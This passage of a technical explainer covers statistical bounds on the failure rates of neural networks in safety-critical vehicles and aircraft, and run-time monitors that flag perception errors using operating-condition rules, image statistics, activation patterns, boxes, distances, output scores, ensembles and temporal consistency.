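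The most useful part of a coverage report is the list of what the tests missed. For example, TinyTaxiNet's developers could search for realistic runway images that activate the neurons its test set left inactive, and check the network's outputs on them. If they find none, they could use a verifier to try to prove that the neurons stay inactive for every input in a specified set. They could also delete the neurons, which would not change any test result. But deletion is risky without a proof, because the network may need one of those neurons to handle a rare condition missing from the available images.

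## From passed tests to a bound on the failure rate

A coverage score gives no probability of failure because it doesn't account for how often each kind of input occurs in use. Suppose a network that processes images from a car's camera fails on 0.1 per cent of daytime images and 2 per cent of night-time images, and 10 per cent of the images in use are taken at night. In use, the network fails on 0.9 × 0.1 + 0.1 × 2 = 0.29 per cent of images. It fails on 1.05 per cent of a test suite with equal numbers of day and night images, a sensible choice for coverage, and on 0.1 per cent of a suite with only daytime images.

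To estimate the failure rate in real driving, testers need a sample with the same mix of inputs. The probability distribution of inputs in real driving is called the operational profile. If testers draw inputs from it at random, the system is as likely to fail on each test as on an input in real driving, so the results support a statistical claim about the failure rate.

Tests chosen by a search for errors do not give a reliable bound on the failure rate, as DSA's poor estimates of accuracy showed. *Statistical Analysis and Runtime Monitoring for an AI-based Autonomous Centerline Tracking System* (He and Schumann, 2024) describes simulations that test a network for steering an aircraft along a runway. These have the same limitation because they concentrate on the boundary between safe and unsafe conditions.

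### The zero-failure bound

Let p be the probability that the network fails on an input drawn from the operational profile. It passes one test with probability 1 − p, and n independent tests with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. To get a bound at 95 per cent confidence, the tester finds the failure rate at which a clean run would have only a 5 per cent chance:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking logarithms gives n ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3. For small p, ln(1 − p) is almost exactly −p, so

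p ≈ 3/n

After n passes and no failures, the tester can state with 95 per cent confidence that the failure rate is below 3/n. For 99 per cent confidence, the bound is 4.6/n. Showing with 95 per cent confidence that the rate is below one in a million takes about three million tests without a failure. Each of He and Schumann's simulations lasts about three minutes, so three million of them would take one simulator about 17 years.

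Salako and Zhao (2022) explain in *The Unnecessity of Assuming Statistically Independent Tests in Bayesian Software Reliability Assessments* that 95 per cent confidence means a system worse than the bound would have had at most a 5 per cent chance of passing every test. It does not mean that this system has a 95 per cent chance of meeting the bound, because that chance also depends on how likely the system was to be good before the tests.

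Tests that include some failures still give a bound, but a higher one. With one failure in n tests, the bound rises to 4.7/n, and with two, to 6.3/n. A team that planned three million tests and saw one failure can claim a failure rate below 1.6 in a million.

The same reasoning applies to operating time. If failures occur at a constant rate λ per hour, the chance of running for t hours without a failure is e^(−λt), and setting this to 0.05 gives λ ≈ 3/t. Showing a rate below one in a billion per hour takes about three billion failure-free hours, or 340,000 years for a single system.

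A failure rate per input is very different from a failure rate per hour. A camera network that processes ten images a second processes a million in 28 hours, so one failure per million images means about one failure a day. *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (Butler and Finelli, 1993) converts a maximum failure probability of 10⁻⁹ for a ten-hour flight into a maximum failure rate of 2.8 × 10⁻¹⁵ per input, at ten inputs a second.

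Their conversion assumes that one wrong output makes the system fail. A tracker that combines outputs from many images may tolerate one wrong output, so developers need to know how network errors lead to system failures. *Safety Process for AI-based Application* (Dalla Corte, 2026), a thesis written with the helicopter maker Leonardo, proposes measuring how often the error in a network's output exceeds a threshold. It leaves converting that frequency into a failure probability per flight hour to future work.

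### Why testing alone cannot show ultra-high reliability

In *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, Littlewood and Strigini (1993) show that a requirement of at most one failure in a billion hours is reasonable, even though it sounds very strict. Across a fleet of 1,000 aircraft over 30 years, it still leaves about a 10 per cent chance of at least one failure of a given critical system, and each aircraft has many such systems.

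Butler and Finelli calculate the expected time to the first failure of a system that just meets their ten-hour flight requirement. It is 1.1 million years with one copy on test and 114 years with 10,000 copies.

They also examine two shortcuts. One is to fix bugs as they appear and extrapolate the falling failure rate. In one experimental program, the failure rate per input fell from 0.98 to 0.0008 over six bug fixes. If the trend continued, the developers would have to remove 23 bugs to reach the target, and finding the last one would take 340,000 years.

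The other shortcut is to run several independently written versions and take a vote. If each of three versions fails on one input in a million, and they fail independently, at least two fail together on only about three inputs in a trillion. But in an experiment by Knight and Leveson, 27 versions of a program failed together far more often than independence predicts. Testing also cannot establish independence at the level required. If joint failures occur once in ten million hours, a century of testing will probably show none. Neural networks also tend to share mistakes, so a vote among them has the same problem.

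The one exception in Butler and Finelli's figures is a system that receives one input a month and takes a tenth of a second to test on each input. It would need only 16 days of testing because it makes so few decisions per flight hour. They regard this case as irrelevant to real-time control, but it could matter for an emergency function that is rarely needed, provided that someone can check the outputs quickly and the test inputs represent real emergencies.

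Littlewood and Strigini reach the same conclusion by a Bayesian route, which starts with a probability distribution for the failure rate and updates it with the test results. For an observer who starts with no useful knowledge, the chance that a system survives another t hours after t₀ failure-free hours is

t₀ / (t₀ + t)

After 1,000 failure-free hours, the chance of another 1,000 is therefore only 50 per cent. An observer would need to see a billion failure-free hours to have a 50 per cent chance of another billion.

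The best-known calculation for cars is in Kalra and Paddock's *Driving to Safety* (2016). Human drivers in the United States caused 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles in 2013. A self-driving car would have to drive 275 million miles without a death to show with 95 per cent confidence that it is no worse. A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour would need 12.5 years to cover that distance. Estimating the car's death rate to within 20 per cent would take 8.8 billion miles, because the testers would have to observe about 96 deaths.

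These results mean that testing before release cannot show that a failure rate is very low, but it can still provide useful evidence. A thousand cars could drive the 275 million miles in 15 months, but they would expose the public to the risk while doing so. Injuries are about 70 times as common as deaths, so a few million miles can support a claim about the injury rate.

Simulation can supply the miles. *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* (Zhao, Salako and colleagues, 2020) reports that the self-driving company Waymo had simulated over 10 billion by 2020. But simulated driving without failures bounds the failure rate only in the simulator. To apply a bound of one in a billion to the road, engineers must show that the dangerous situations missing from the simulator together occur no more often than that.

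### Starting with prior evidence

If the developers already have good reason to trust the system, fewer tests may be enough. An ordinary Bayesian analysis can take that trust into account, but it needs a complete prior distribution, which assigns a probability to every range of failure rates. Few assessors can justify that much detail, and when there are hardly any failures in the test data, the details of the prior can determine the result.

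Conservative Bayesian inference (CBI) requires only the beliefs an assessor can defend. It then finds the prior consistent with them that gives the least confidence in the system. In the version by Zhao and colleagues, the assessor states a probability θ that the failure rate is at or below an engineering goal ε, and a floor below which the rate cannot lie. After n failure-free miles, the lowest possible confidence that the rate meets a less strict bound p is

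θ(1 − ε)ⁿ / [θ(1 − ε)ⁿ + (1 − θ)(1 − p)ⁿ]

In this worst case, a good system only just meets the goal and a bad one only just misses the bound, so they are as hard as possible to tell apart.

The next table applies the formula to Kalra and Paddock's target, with a goal 100 times stricter than the human death rate:

| Prior confidence in the goal (θ) | Failure-free miles needed for 95 per cent confidence in the bound |
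|---|---|
| 50 per cent | 273 million |
| 80 per cent | 144 million |
| 90 per cent | 69 million |
| 95 per cent | 0 |

*Assessing the Safety and Reliability of Autonomous Vehicles from Road Testing* (2019), an earlier version of the study, also gives the 69 million figure and compares it with the 275 million. The reduction comes entirely from the prior. An assessor who begins 95 per cent confident needs no road tests, so the justification for that confidence matters most.

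A development method's good track record does not by itself justify a strong prior. Littlewood and Strigini show that an observer who knows only that a method has succeeded n times out of n should give it a probability of (n + 1)/(n + 2) of succeeding next time. Reaching 90 per cent takes eight successes, and each would need its own evidence that the system met the goal. Zhao and colleagues suggest a more promising source of confidence, a simple safety subsystem that can stop the car and that engineers can verify by conventional methods. Such a subsystem supports a strong prior for the whole car, but not for the perception network inside it.

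The prior also determines how much a single failure matters. Salako and Muhammad (2026), in *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software*, consider a component that decides whether to allow or override a car's planned manoeuvre. It can fail by intervening needlessly or by missing a danger. Their assessor starts 90 per cent confident that the component fails on at most about one decision in ten billion. The component then makes 900 billion correct decisions, followed by one mistake. If the log records the kind of mistake, regaining the lost confidence takes about ten trillion more correct decisions. If the log records only that a failure occurred, the calculated number is roughly a thousandth of that.

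Leaving out the type of failure makes the result more optimistic here, although it may look cautious. The effect is stronger if the assessor has set no minimum rate for each type. Under the worst-case prior, a good component never intervenes needlessly, so one needless intervention proves that this component is bad, and no later success can restore confidence. This prior is extreme, but the assessor's stated beliefs do not exclude it.

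CBI is conservative only about the claim being assessed. Salako and Muhammad (2025), in *Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems*, calculate the lowest chance that a system will handle its next m demands without failure. The prior that minimises this chance differs from the one that minimises confidence in a bound on the failure rate, so an assessor who needs both claims has to do both calculations.

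### Testing rare conditions more often

Random testing spends most of its effort on ordinary inputs. Importance sampling draws dangerous ones more often and corrects for this afterwards. If the operational profile gives an input x probability P(x) and the tester draws it with probability Q(x), the estimated failure rate is

(1/n) × sum of P(x)/Q(x) over the tests that fail

Suppose one image in 10,000 shows a pedestrian stepping out from behind a van, and the network fails on 1 per cent of these images and on no others. The true failure rate is one in a million, so three million random tests would find about three failures. If the tester instead uses such images for half of the tests, 2,000 tests include 1,000 of them and find about ten failures. Each failure has a weight of 0.0001/0.5 = 0.0002, so the estimated failure rate is 10 × 0.0002/2,000, which is again one in a million.

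The method requires the tester to know how common the rare condition is. If the pedestrian images are ten times as common as assumed, the true failure rate is ten times the estimate. The tester must also know which conditions are likely to cause failures. If the network also fails on one ordinary image in 100,000, the true rate is 11 in a million, but the 1,000 ordinary tests have a 99 per cent chance of finding none of these failures. Importance sampling is therefore a good way to measure a known danger, but it is poor at ruling out unknown ones. Salako and Muhammad (2026) note that methods of this kind typically need validated simulation models or detailed data.

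Another approach is to divide the inputs into categories, or strata, and test each separately. If category i accounts for a share wᵢ of use and passes nᵢ random tests without failure, the 95 per cent bound on the overall failure rate is

3 × the largest value of wᵢ/nᵢ

The worst case puts all the undetected failures in the category with the fewest tests for its share of use. The bound is lowest when the tests match the operational profile, and it is then 3/n, exactly as before. Stratifying therefore does not reduce the number of clean tests needed, but it can protect the claim if the profile changes. The table gives the bounds after three million clean tests, in failures per million images:

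| Day tests | Night tests | Bound if 10 per cent of driving is at night | Bound if 40 per cent is at night |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.7 million | 0.3 million | 1.0 | 4.0 |
| 1.5 million | 1.5 million | 1.8 | 1.2 |

Stratifying does save tests when other evidence covers a category. If a verifier has proved that a controller behaves correctly in conditions that make up 90 per cent of its use, failures can occur only in the other 10 per cent, and 300,000 failure-free tests there are enough to bound the overall failure rate at one in a million. As with importance sampling, each category's share of use must be accurate, and the tests within each category must still be random.

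### Bounds from learning theory

A generalisation bound is an upper limit on a network's failure rate, calculated from its performance on the training data. Such bounds are appealing because developers would not need a separate test set. One of the objectives that He and Schumann list from EASA's guidance is for applicants to provide "quantifiable generalization guarantees".

The simplest bound counts the networks that training could have produced. Call this number H. A network with failure rate e gets all n training examples right with probability at most e^(−en), so the chance that any of the H candidates is this bad and still looks perfect is at most H × e^(−en). Setting this to 0.05 gives

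e = (ln H + 3)/n

Suppose a small digit classifier has 60,000 weights of 32 bits each and is trained on 60,000 images. The number of possible weight settings, H, is 2 to the power of 1.92 million, so ln H is 1.33 million and the bound on the failure rate is 2,200 per cent. A bound of 1 per cent would require 133 million training images. The bound is so loose because it covers every possible setting of the weights, including those that training would never produce.

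Better bounds rely on trained networks being simpler than their number of weights suggests. If developers could compress the classifier to 1,000 bytes without introducing training errors, the formula would give a bound of 9 per cent. In 2017 Gintare Karolina Dziugaite and Daniel Roy calculated bounds of 16 to 22 per cent for networks that separated two groups of digits; the networks' actual error was about 3 per cent. This was an advance in explaining why networks generalise, but such bounds are of little use in supporting a claimed failure rate of one in a million.

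The formula is useful when there are few candidates. If the developers fix the network before drawing the test data, H is 1, so ln H is zero and the bound is 3/n, the same as the zero-failure bound. If they run 20 finished networks on the same test set and keep one that makes no errors, ln 20 is about 3, so the bound doubles to about 6/n. A fresh test set is therefore much more informative than the training data, and developers can reuse it a few times with only a modest increase in the bound.

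### How the bound breaks

All these calculations assume that the operational profile stays the same. If no kind of input becomes more than c times as common as it was in testing, the failure rate can rise by at most a factor of c. This limit does not apply when kinds of input appear that were absent from the profile, so a bound from tests in summer does not cover driving in snow.

Dependence between tests can be just as damaging. Suppose a team records 28 one-hour drives at ten images a second, and the network gets all of the roughly one million images right. Treating the images as independent gives a bound of three in a million. But suppose low sun makes the network fail throughout one drive in 50. Its true failure rate is then 2 per cent, nearly 7,000 times the bound, yet it had a 57 per cent chance of passing all 28 drives. Counting each drive as one test gives a valid bound of about 10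 per cent.

Salako and Zhao analyse the extreme case, in which every test has the same result as the first. A system with a failure rate of one in 10,000 then passes any number of tests with probability 0.9999, so tests after the first add no evidence. They also show that if an assessor slightly doubts that test results are independent, for example by allowing a 5 per cent chance that successes cluster, worst-case confidence in a bound of one in 10,000 first rises and then falls towards zero as the system passes more tests without failing. It falls because clustering becomes a better explanation for such a long run of successes.

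This result assumes the worst-case distribution of the doubt, so it does not mean that testers should stop early to protect their confidence. *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* (2022) finds that assuming independence sometimes makes little or no difference. The practical remedy is to sample separate drives, places and days instead of recording more images from the same ones.

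Wrong labels can hide failures. If the oracle misses a random half of the failures, the bound doubles to 6/n. If a labeller overlooks the same distant pedestrians as the network, no number of tests will reveal those failures. Wrong labels can also make correct outputs look like failures. If one label in 1,000 is wrong, three million tests produce about 3,000 apparent failures that someone has to check.

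Sometimes the right label depends on what would have happened without the monitor. If a monitor makes a car brake and nothing goes wrong, the log does not show whether braking was necessary. Salako and Muhammad's 2026 paper describes how engineers simulate what would have happened otherwise, but its reliability calculations treat the resulting labels as correct.

The bound applies to one fixed network. Littlewood and Strigini point out that even a bug fix in ordinary software can introduce a worse fault, and that only a long failure-free run afterwards can rule this out. Retraining changes a network more than a bug fix changes a program. Developers can run the old tests on the new network, but if they used the failures to guide the retraining, they need a fresh sample. A team that retrains every month and wants a bound of one in a million needs to run three million tests without a failure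 each month, unless it has other evidence that the new version is no worse.

Given these limits, staged release relies on smaller claims. In a proposal by Bishop and colleagues, described in the same 2026 paper, past safe operation justifies a limited period of further use, and each safe period supports the next. By Littlewood and Strigini's formula, 19,000 failure-free hours give a 95 per cent chance of another 1,000. That may be enough to justify a small trial with a fallback, but it falls far short of demonstrating a rate of one failure in a billion hours.

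## Building a run-time monitor

A fallback helps only if the run-time monitor switches to it in time. The monitor has no correct answers to compare the network's outputs with, because nobody labels images while the car is moving. *Runtime Monitoring DNN-based Perception (via the Lens of Formal Methods)* (Cheng, Luttenberger and Yan, 2023) lists four indirect sources of evidence: other sensors, knowledge of the world such as Newton's laws, consistency between successive outputs, and the network's internal activity.

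### What a monitor can check

*Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning* (Dario, Chenevier et al., 2026) sorts monitors by what they examine. An operational design domain (ODD) monitor checks whether the system is within its intended operating conditions, usually with data from other sensors such as GPS. An out-of-distribution (OOD) monitor compares the input with the training data. An out-of-model-scope (OMS) monitor examines the network's activations or output for signs that this particular network is wrong.

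The last term comes from Guérin, Delmas and colleagues (2022), in *Out-Of-Distribution Detection Is Not All You Need*, who define the model scope of a network f as

D = {x : f(x) = Ω(x)}

where Ω(x) is the correct answer for x. A perfect monitor would accept every input in D and reject all others. Two networks trained on the same data usually have different scopes, so a perfect monitor for one would make mistakes on the other.

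Whether an input is unusual doesn't determine whether it is inside the model scope. Guérin and colleagues brightened CIFAR-10 photographs by a factor of four, which lowered a classifier's accuracy from 94 to 38 per cent. The classifier still recognised one of the brightened cats, but it mistook an unaltered frog for a ship. An ideal OOD monitor would have wrongly rejected the cat and wrongly accepted the frog. The definition of OOD also doesn't specify how unusual an input must be. At a brightness factor of two, the classifier was still right 80 per cent of the time, and it is unclear whether those images count as OOD.

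An OMS monitor addresses the real problem more directly, but it depends on the network's own activity, which an unusual input may disturb. OOD and ODD monitors do not have this weakness. In Dario and colleagues' experiment with runway images, the three kinds of monitor caught largely different errors.

Many researchers also call activation monitors "OOD detectors". Dario and colleagues classify these as OMS monitors, because an unusual activation may come from an unusual input or from the network processing an ordinary one incorrectly.

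According to *Mechanistic Interpretability for Learning Assurance of a Vision-Based Landing System* (2026), EASA's guidance distinguishes between monitoring a network's input, its output and its "situation representation", which is its internal description of the scene. The paper proposes a monitor for the internal description. Developers first identify the internal features that the network's final stage relies on. If those features are absent for an image, the system discards the prediction, even if the image looks normal and the output has high confidence. Like Guérin and colleagues, the paper calls such an image out of model scope, but its definition is narrower because a network can have all the right features and still give a wrong answer.

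### Rules on operating conditions

ODD monitors are the simplest to build. Torens, Jünger and colleagues (2025), in *Runtime monitoring of operational design domain to safeguard machine learning components*, tested one on a drone that stood in for an air taxi. A network searched the images from a downward-facing camera for people on the landing site, so that the aircraft could abort its landing. They built the monitor in four steps:

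1. Choose conditions that affect the network and that other sensors can measure. People look smaller from higher up, speed blurs the image, tilting the camera changes a person's outline, and location determines the background.
2. Set a range for each condition. From the available training data and engineering judgement, they chose heights of 20 to 50 metres, speeds up to 10 metres a second, camera angles within 10 degrees of vertical, and a set of geofences on the airfield.
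3. Convert the sensor readings into those conditions. GPS gives altitude relative to a smooth model of the Earth, so the software subtracts the terrain elevation on a map to get the height above ground.
4. Compare the current values with the ranges during flight, and raise an alarm if any value is outside its range.

The drone itself was allowed to fly at altitudes of up to 100 metres and speeds of up to 15 metres a second. An alarm therefore meant that the network was working outside the conditions its developers had planned for, not that the flight was unsafe. If the permitted range of one condition depends on another, as with speed and altitude in the take-off example, the rule has to check the two together.

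Engineers can read, test and certify such rules, but the rules cover only what the sensors measure. Dario and colleagues defined an ODD for a network that finds the runway during landing. The ODD requires clear daylight, good weather, a fully visible runway and a position inside an approach cone, defined by ranges for distance, two path angles, roll, pitch and yaw. Their dataset had no record of the weather, so their monitor checked only the cone and would accept an approach in fog if the aircraft was inside it.

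The same rules can check the training data. Only 7,868 of the 12,212 training images (64 per cent) were inside the cone, and Dario and colleagues removed the rest before training.

Engineers can have a monitor learn from data instead of writing every rule by hand. *Runtime Monitors for Operational Design Domains of Black-Box ML-Models* describes monitors that learn from sequences of observations to predict whether a system is about to leave its ODD. Such a warning could give the fallback time to take over.

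### Limits on image properties

Torens and colleagues also built an OOD monitor, which reduces each image to four numbers between 0 and 1. They chose the four properties after interviewing experts on machine perception:

| Property | Calculation | Possible problem |
|---|---|---|
| Brightness | Average grey value, divided by 255 | Under- or overexposure |
| Saturation | Average colour saturation, divided by 255 | Haze |
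| Entropy | −Σ p(i) log₂ p(i), divided by 8 | Low contrast |
| Edges | Share of pixels with a value of at least 25 after an edge-detecting filter | Blur |

Here p(i) is the share of pixels with grey value i. If half the pixels in an image are black and half are white, the sum is 1 and the entropy score is 1/8. An image that uses all 256 grey values equally scores 1.

To set the monitor's limits, the developers calculate each property for every training image, fit a beta distribution (a flexible curve for values between 0 and 1) to the results, and cut off its extremes at a chosen quantile. Dario and colleagues used the same four properties, and their monitor raised an alarm if any was outside its limits. If each property's limits exclude 1 per cent of training images, the four together can exclude up to 4 per cent, even if nothing is wrong with those images.

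Separate limits on each property miss unusual combinations, such as a fairly bright image with fairly few edges when bright training images always had many. Torens and colleagues therefore also used the Mahalanobis distance, which accounts for the relationships between properties.

None of this detects unfamiliar content. A cow on the landing site might not change the average brightness or the number of edges much. Dario and colleagues note that detecting new kinds of object requires methods complex enough to interpret the image. One option is to train an autoencoder on the training images and raise an alarm when it reconstructs a new image badly.

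### Stored activation patterns

Cheng, Nührenberg and Yasuoka (2018), in *Runtime Monitoring Neuron Activation Patterns*, built an early OMS monitor that records which neurons are active:

1. Choose a ReLU layer close to the output, where neurons tend to represent high-level features.
2. Run the trained network on its training images again and keep the ones it classifies correctly.
3. For each of these images, write 1 for every active neuron in the layer and 0 for every inactive one.
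4. Store the resulting patterns in a separate set for each class.
5. Enlarge each set with every pattern that differs from a stored one in at most γ places. The number of places in which two patterns differ is their Hamming distance.

In operation, the monitor checks whether the current pattern is in the set for the class the network predicted, and raises an alarm if it is not.

Suppose the layer has three neurons and the only stored pattern for "stop sign" is 001. With γ = 0 the monitor accepts only 001. With γ = 1 it also accepts 101, 011 and 000. With γ = 2 it accepts every pattern except 110, so it is nearly useless. Real layers are larger and leave more room to adjust γ. In a layer of 40 neurons, setting γ = 2 adds at most 820 patterns for each stored one, out of about a trillion possible patterns. On a digit classifier with a layer of that size, the share of test images that caused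 an alarm fell from 7.7 per cent at γ = 0 to 0.6 per cent at γ = 2.

The monitor stores the patterns in a binary decision diagram, a compact flowchart that checks one neuron at a time, so a lookup takes at most one step per neuron. Building the diagram is harder, and Cheng and colleagues put the practical limit at around 200 neurons. Another group ran out of memory at 84 neurons on a laptop with 8 gigabytes. For larger layers, developers can monitor only the neurons that most strongly influence the predicted class. If the monitored layer comes immediately before the output, these are the neurons with the largest weights. A newer version, described in the tutorial by Cheng and colleagues, stores the patterns in a plain array and compares them all in parallel on a graphics processor.

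The pattern records only whether a neuron's activation is above zero, so activations of 0.1 and 50 both become 1. *Provably-Robust Runtime Monitoring of Neuron Activation Patterns* (2020) includes the option of using the neuron's average activation over the training data as the cut-off instead, but each neuron still contributes only one bit.

### Boxes around activations

Henzinger, Lukina and Schilling (2019), in *Outside the Box*, keep the activation values. For each class, they record every neuron's lowest and highest activation over the correctly classified training images, much as boundary coverage does. Together these ranges form a box with one dimension per neuron. In operation, the monitor raises an alarm if any neuron is outside its range in the predicted class's box. Developers can also add a small margin δ on both sides, so that neuron i may take any value in

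[min aᵢ − δ, max aᵢ + δ]

where the minimum and maximum are over the training images.

Wu, Falcone and Bensalem (2021), in *Customizable Reference Runtime Monitoring of Neural Networks using Resolution Boxes*, give an example small enough to work by hand. Two neurons produce these activations on five training images, which can all belong to one class:

| Training image | A | B | C | D | E |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
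| First neuron | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.6 | 1.0 |
| Second neuron | 0.5 | 1.0 | 0.8 | 0.2 | 0.3 |

The first neuron's activation ranges from 0.1 to 1.0 and the second's from 0.2 to 1.0, so the box is [0.1, 1.0] × [0.2, 1.0]. A new image produces activations (0.6, 0.7), which are inside the box, so the monitor accepts the prediction. But no training image produced similar activations. Three of the training points are at the upper left of the box and two are at the lower right, with empty space between them.

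The remedy is to divide the points into clusters and give each cluster its own box. The three points on the left have the box [0.1, 0.2] × [0.5, 1.0], and the two on the right have [0.6, 1.0] × [0.2, 0.3]. The monitor accepts an input if its activations are in either box, so it now rejects (0.6, 0.7). The accepted area shrinks from 0.72 to 0.05 + 0.04 = 0.09, an eighth of what it was. Wu and colleagues estimate this fraction with a grid that has as many rows and columns as there are training points. The small boxes touch 7 of the 25 cells, so the estimate is 28 per cent. It is higher than an eighth because a whole cell is counted even if a box covers only a corner of it.

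Tighter boxes also reject more inputs that the network handles correctly. An image with activations (0.24, 0.7) is very close to the left-hand cluster, and the network is probably right about it, but it is just outside the box. A margin of 0.05 brings it back in:

| New activations | One box | Two boxes | Two boxes with a margin of 0.05 |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0.15, 0.7) | accept | accept | accept |
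| (0.24, 0.7) | accept | reject | accept |
| (0.6, 0.7) | accept | reject | reject |

Empty space is a bigger problem with more neurons. If two clusters sit at opposite ends of the box and each spans half of every neuron's range, the clusters fill half the box with two neurons but only 0.2 per cent of it with ten.

Henzinger and colleagues choose the number of clusters by adding one at a time until the sum of squared distances from the points to their cluster centres falls by less than a threshold τ. In the five-point example, going from one cluster to two reduces the sum by 80 per cent, and going from two to three reduces it by 50 per cent, so a threshold of 60 per cent gives two clusters. With the 7 per cent threshold they used for most of their datasets, each point in the example would get its own box, and the monitor would reject every input that did not exactly match a training image.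 For a set of traffic signs with few images per class, they raised τ to 30 per cent and enlarged the boxes by a tenth.

The boxes should be built only from training images that the network classifies correctly. One network in Guérin and colleagues' experiments misclassified only 127 of its 50,000 training images, but such images tend to be outliers, and a single outlier can greatly enlarge a box.

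Wu and colleagues put the errors to use by building a second set of boxes around them. If the activations are only in a box for correct answers, the monitor accepts the prediction. If they are also in a box for errors, it reports that it is uncertain, and in all other cases it rejects. In their example, a network assigns six training inputs to class 1, four of them correctly and two wrongly:

| Network's answer | Correct | Correct | Correct | Correct | Wrong | Wrong |
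|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First neuron | 0.078 | 0.222 | 0.69 | 0.79 | 0.289 | 0.389 |
| Second neuron | 0.062 | 0.162 | 0.61 | 0.71 | 0.281 | 0.381 |

A single box around the four correct points would also contain both errors, so the monitor would return "uncertain" for any similar input. With one box for each pair of correct points, the errors lie in the gap between the boxes and the monitor rejects them. If a monitor often returns "uncertain" even with small boxes, that layer probably produces similar values for the network's right and wrong answers, and developers should try another layer or another type of monitor.

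Developers can also build boxes at several layers and accept an input only if its neuron values fall inside the boxes at every layer. Henzinger and colleagues found that boxes at four layers worked better than octagons at one layer. Octagons are more elaborate shapes that also limit how pairs of neurons vary together. Checking 10,000 digits took 121 seconds with octagons and two seconds with boxes.

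### Distances from familiar activations

A distance shows how unusual the activations are, not just whether they fall inside a box. For one neuron, the usual measure is the z-score, (a − μ)/σ, where μ and σ are the mean and standard deviation of its activation over the training data. If the activations follow a normal distribution, 99.7 per cent of them have z-scores between −3 and 3. Cheng and colleagues warn in their tutorial against assuming a normal distribution. Chebyshev's inequality, which holds for every distribution, guarantees only that at least 89 per cent are in that range.

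The Mahalanobis distance extends the z-score to a whole layer:

d(a) = √((a − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (a − μ))

Here a is the list of activations, μ is their average and Σ is their covariance matrix. Developers usually calculate a separate average for each class. Suppose two neurons each have an average activation of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, and their correlation is 0.9. The activations (2, 2) and (2, −2) have equally ordinary z-scores, but their Mahalanobis distances are 2.1 and 8.9, because one neuron almost never rises while the other falls.

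This distance works badly when a class forms several clusters. In the five-point example, the average is (0.4, 0.56), which lies in the empty space between the clusters. An input with those activations has a distance of zero, so it would look like the most typical member of the class.

A nearest-neighbour monitor avoids the problem by storing the activations of the training images and measuring the distance from a new input's activations to the closest stored ones. The distance is 0.31 for (0.4, 0.56) but only 0.11 for (0.24, 0.7). The monitor often uses the distance to the kth closest image instead, so that one odd training image does not give every input near it a low distance. DSA, the distance-based surprise score, is a similar method.

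### Scores from the output

A classifier's last layer gives each class a number, the logit, and the softmax function turns the logits z₁, …, z_K into positive numbers that add up to 1:

pᵢ = e^(zᵢ) / (e^(z₁) + … + e^(z_K))

The simplest OMS monitor raises an alarm if the largest pᵢ is below a threshold. Henzinger and colleagues point out that this is a special case of a box monitor, with a lower limit on one output and no limits on the rest. A related monitor uses the entropy of the softmax outputs, −Σ pᵢ log₂ pᵢ, which is high when several classes have similar scores.

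Networks often give high confidence scores to inputs that their training did not prepare them to classify. For their tutorial, Cheng and colleagues trained a classifier on handwritten digits, then gave it 10,000 pictures of clothing. It classified about 4,000 of them as digits with softmax scores above 0.95.

Temperature scaling divides every logit by a constant T greater than 1 before applying the softmax. Logits of 6, 2 and 1 give a top score of 0.98 at T = 1 and 0.69 at T = 3. The predicted class stays the same, but scores that were crowded together near 1 spread out, which makes it easier to set a threshold between them. ODIN, a method by Liang, Li and Srikant, also changes the input slightly in the direction that most increases the top score, on the assumption that this raises the score more for familiar inputs. It then applies the threshold to the new score. The extra step requires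 a gradient calculation and a second run of the network.

The energy score uses the logits directly:

E = log(e^(z₁) + … + e^(z_K))

The energy score is the logarithm of the sum of the exponentials of the logits, though some papers put a minus sign in front. It can distinguish inputs that the softmax cannot. The softmax depends only on the differences between logits, so logits of 6, 2 and 1 give the same top score as logits of 2, −2 and −3, but their energy scores are 6.02 and 2.02. If familiar inputs usually produce large logits, a monitor that uses the energy score can reject the second input even though both have the same top softmax score.

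### Ensembles

An ensemble consists of several networks trained for the same task, often from different random starting points. The monitor runs them all and raises an alarm if they disagree. Suppose three networks give probabilities of 0.9, 0.9 and 0.1 that an image contains a pedestrian. Each prediction is confident, with an entropy of 0.47 bits, but their average is 0.63, which has an entropy of 0.95 bits, close to the maximum of 1.

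A monitor can run several networks on each image and compare their outputs. Like differential testing, this misses every error that the networks share, and it multiplies the computing needed by the number of networks. Monte Carlo dropout uses only one network and runs it repeatedly, typically 10 to 50 times per image, with different neurons randomly switched off each time.

### Consistency over time

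Successive camera images show nearly the same scene, so a detector's output should change smoothly. A consistency monitor matches the objects in each image with those in the previous one, for example by how much their outlines overlap. It raises an alarm if an object vanishes for a moment, jumps to another place or has its label change, for example from pedestrian to bicycle. Some monitors also compare each object with the training labels. They divide the image into regions, record the sizes of the objects in each region during training, and raise an alarm if a new object's size does not match those recorded for its region.

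These monitors need only the outputs, but they can be slow to react. Suppose a detector processes ten images a second and loses a pedestrian, and the monitor waits for five images before raising an alarm. A car travelling at 50 kilometres an hour covers about seven metres in that half-second. A shorter wait would cause more alarms about harmless flicker. If the detector misses the pedestrian in every image, its outputs are consistent and the monitor never raises an alarm.

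Kaakai and Raffi propose combining checks on the present, the near past and the near future, and applying them to inputs, internal states and outputs. A check on the current image can then raise an alarm before the slower checks have enough evidence.

### Learning from failures

Most of these monitors learn only what normal or correct behaviour looks like. Developers can instead train a second network to recognise failures, if they have enough labelled examples. *Detecting Neural Network Failures Through Spectral Analysis of Internal Activations* (Arunan J, July 2026) describes such a detector for ResNet-50, a large image classifier, on CIFAR-10.

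The detector reads the activations at five points in the classifier and treats them as signals, like sound. At each point it calculates 112 numbers, which cover the signal's frequencies, its variation at coarse and fine scales, and basic statistics such as the mean and variance. A small recurrent network, a type designed for sequences, takes the five sets in order and estimates the probability that the classification is wrong. Training starts with ordinary errors, then adds rotated, shifted and noisy images, and finally adversarial examples.

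Arunan J reports results as AUROC, the chance that the detector gives a randomly chosen error a higher score than a randomly chosen correct answer. Guessing gives 50 per cent. The detector averaged 79.0 per cent over three training runs, but the runs scored 50.0, 90.9 and 96.2 per cent, so one did no better than guessing. A preliminary version reached only 51.9 per cent on a smaller classifier, ResNet-18.

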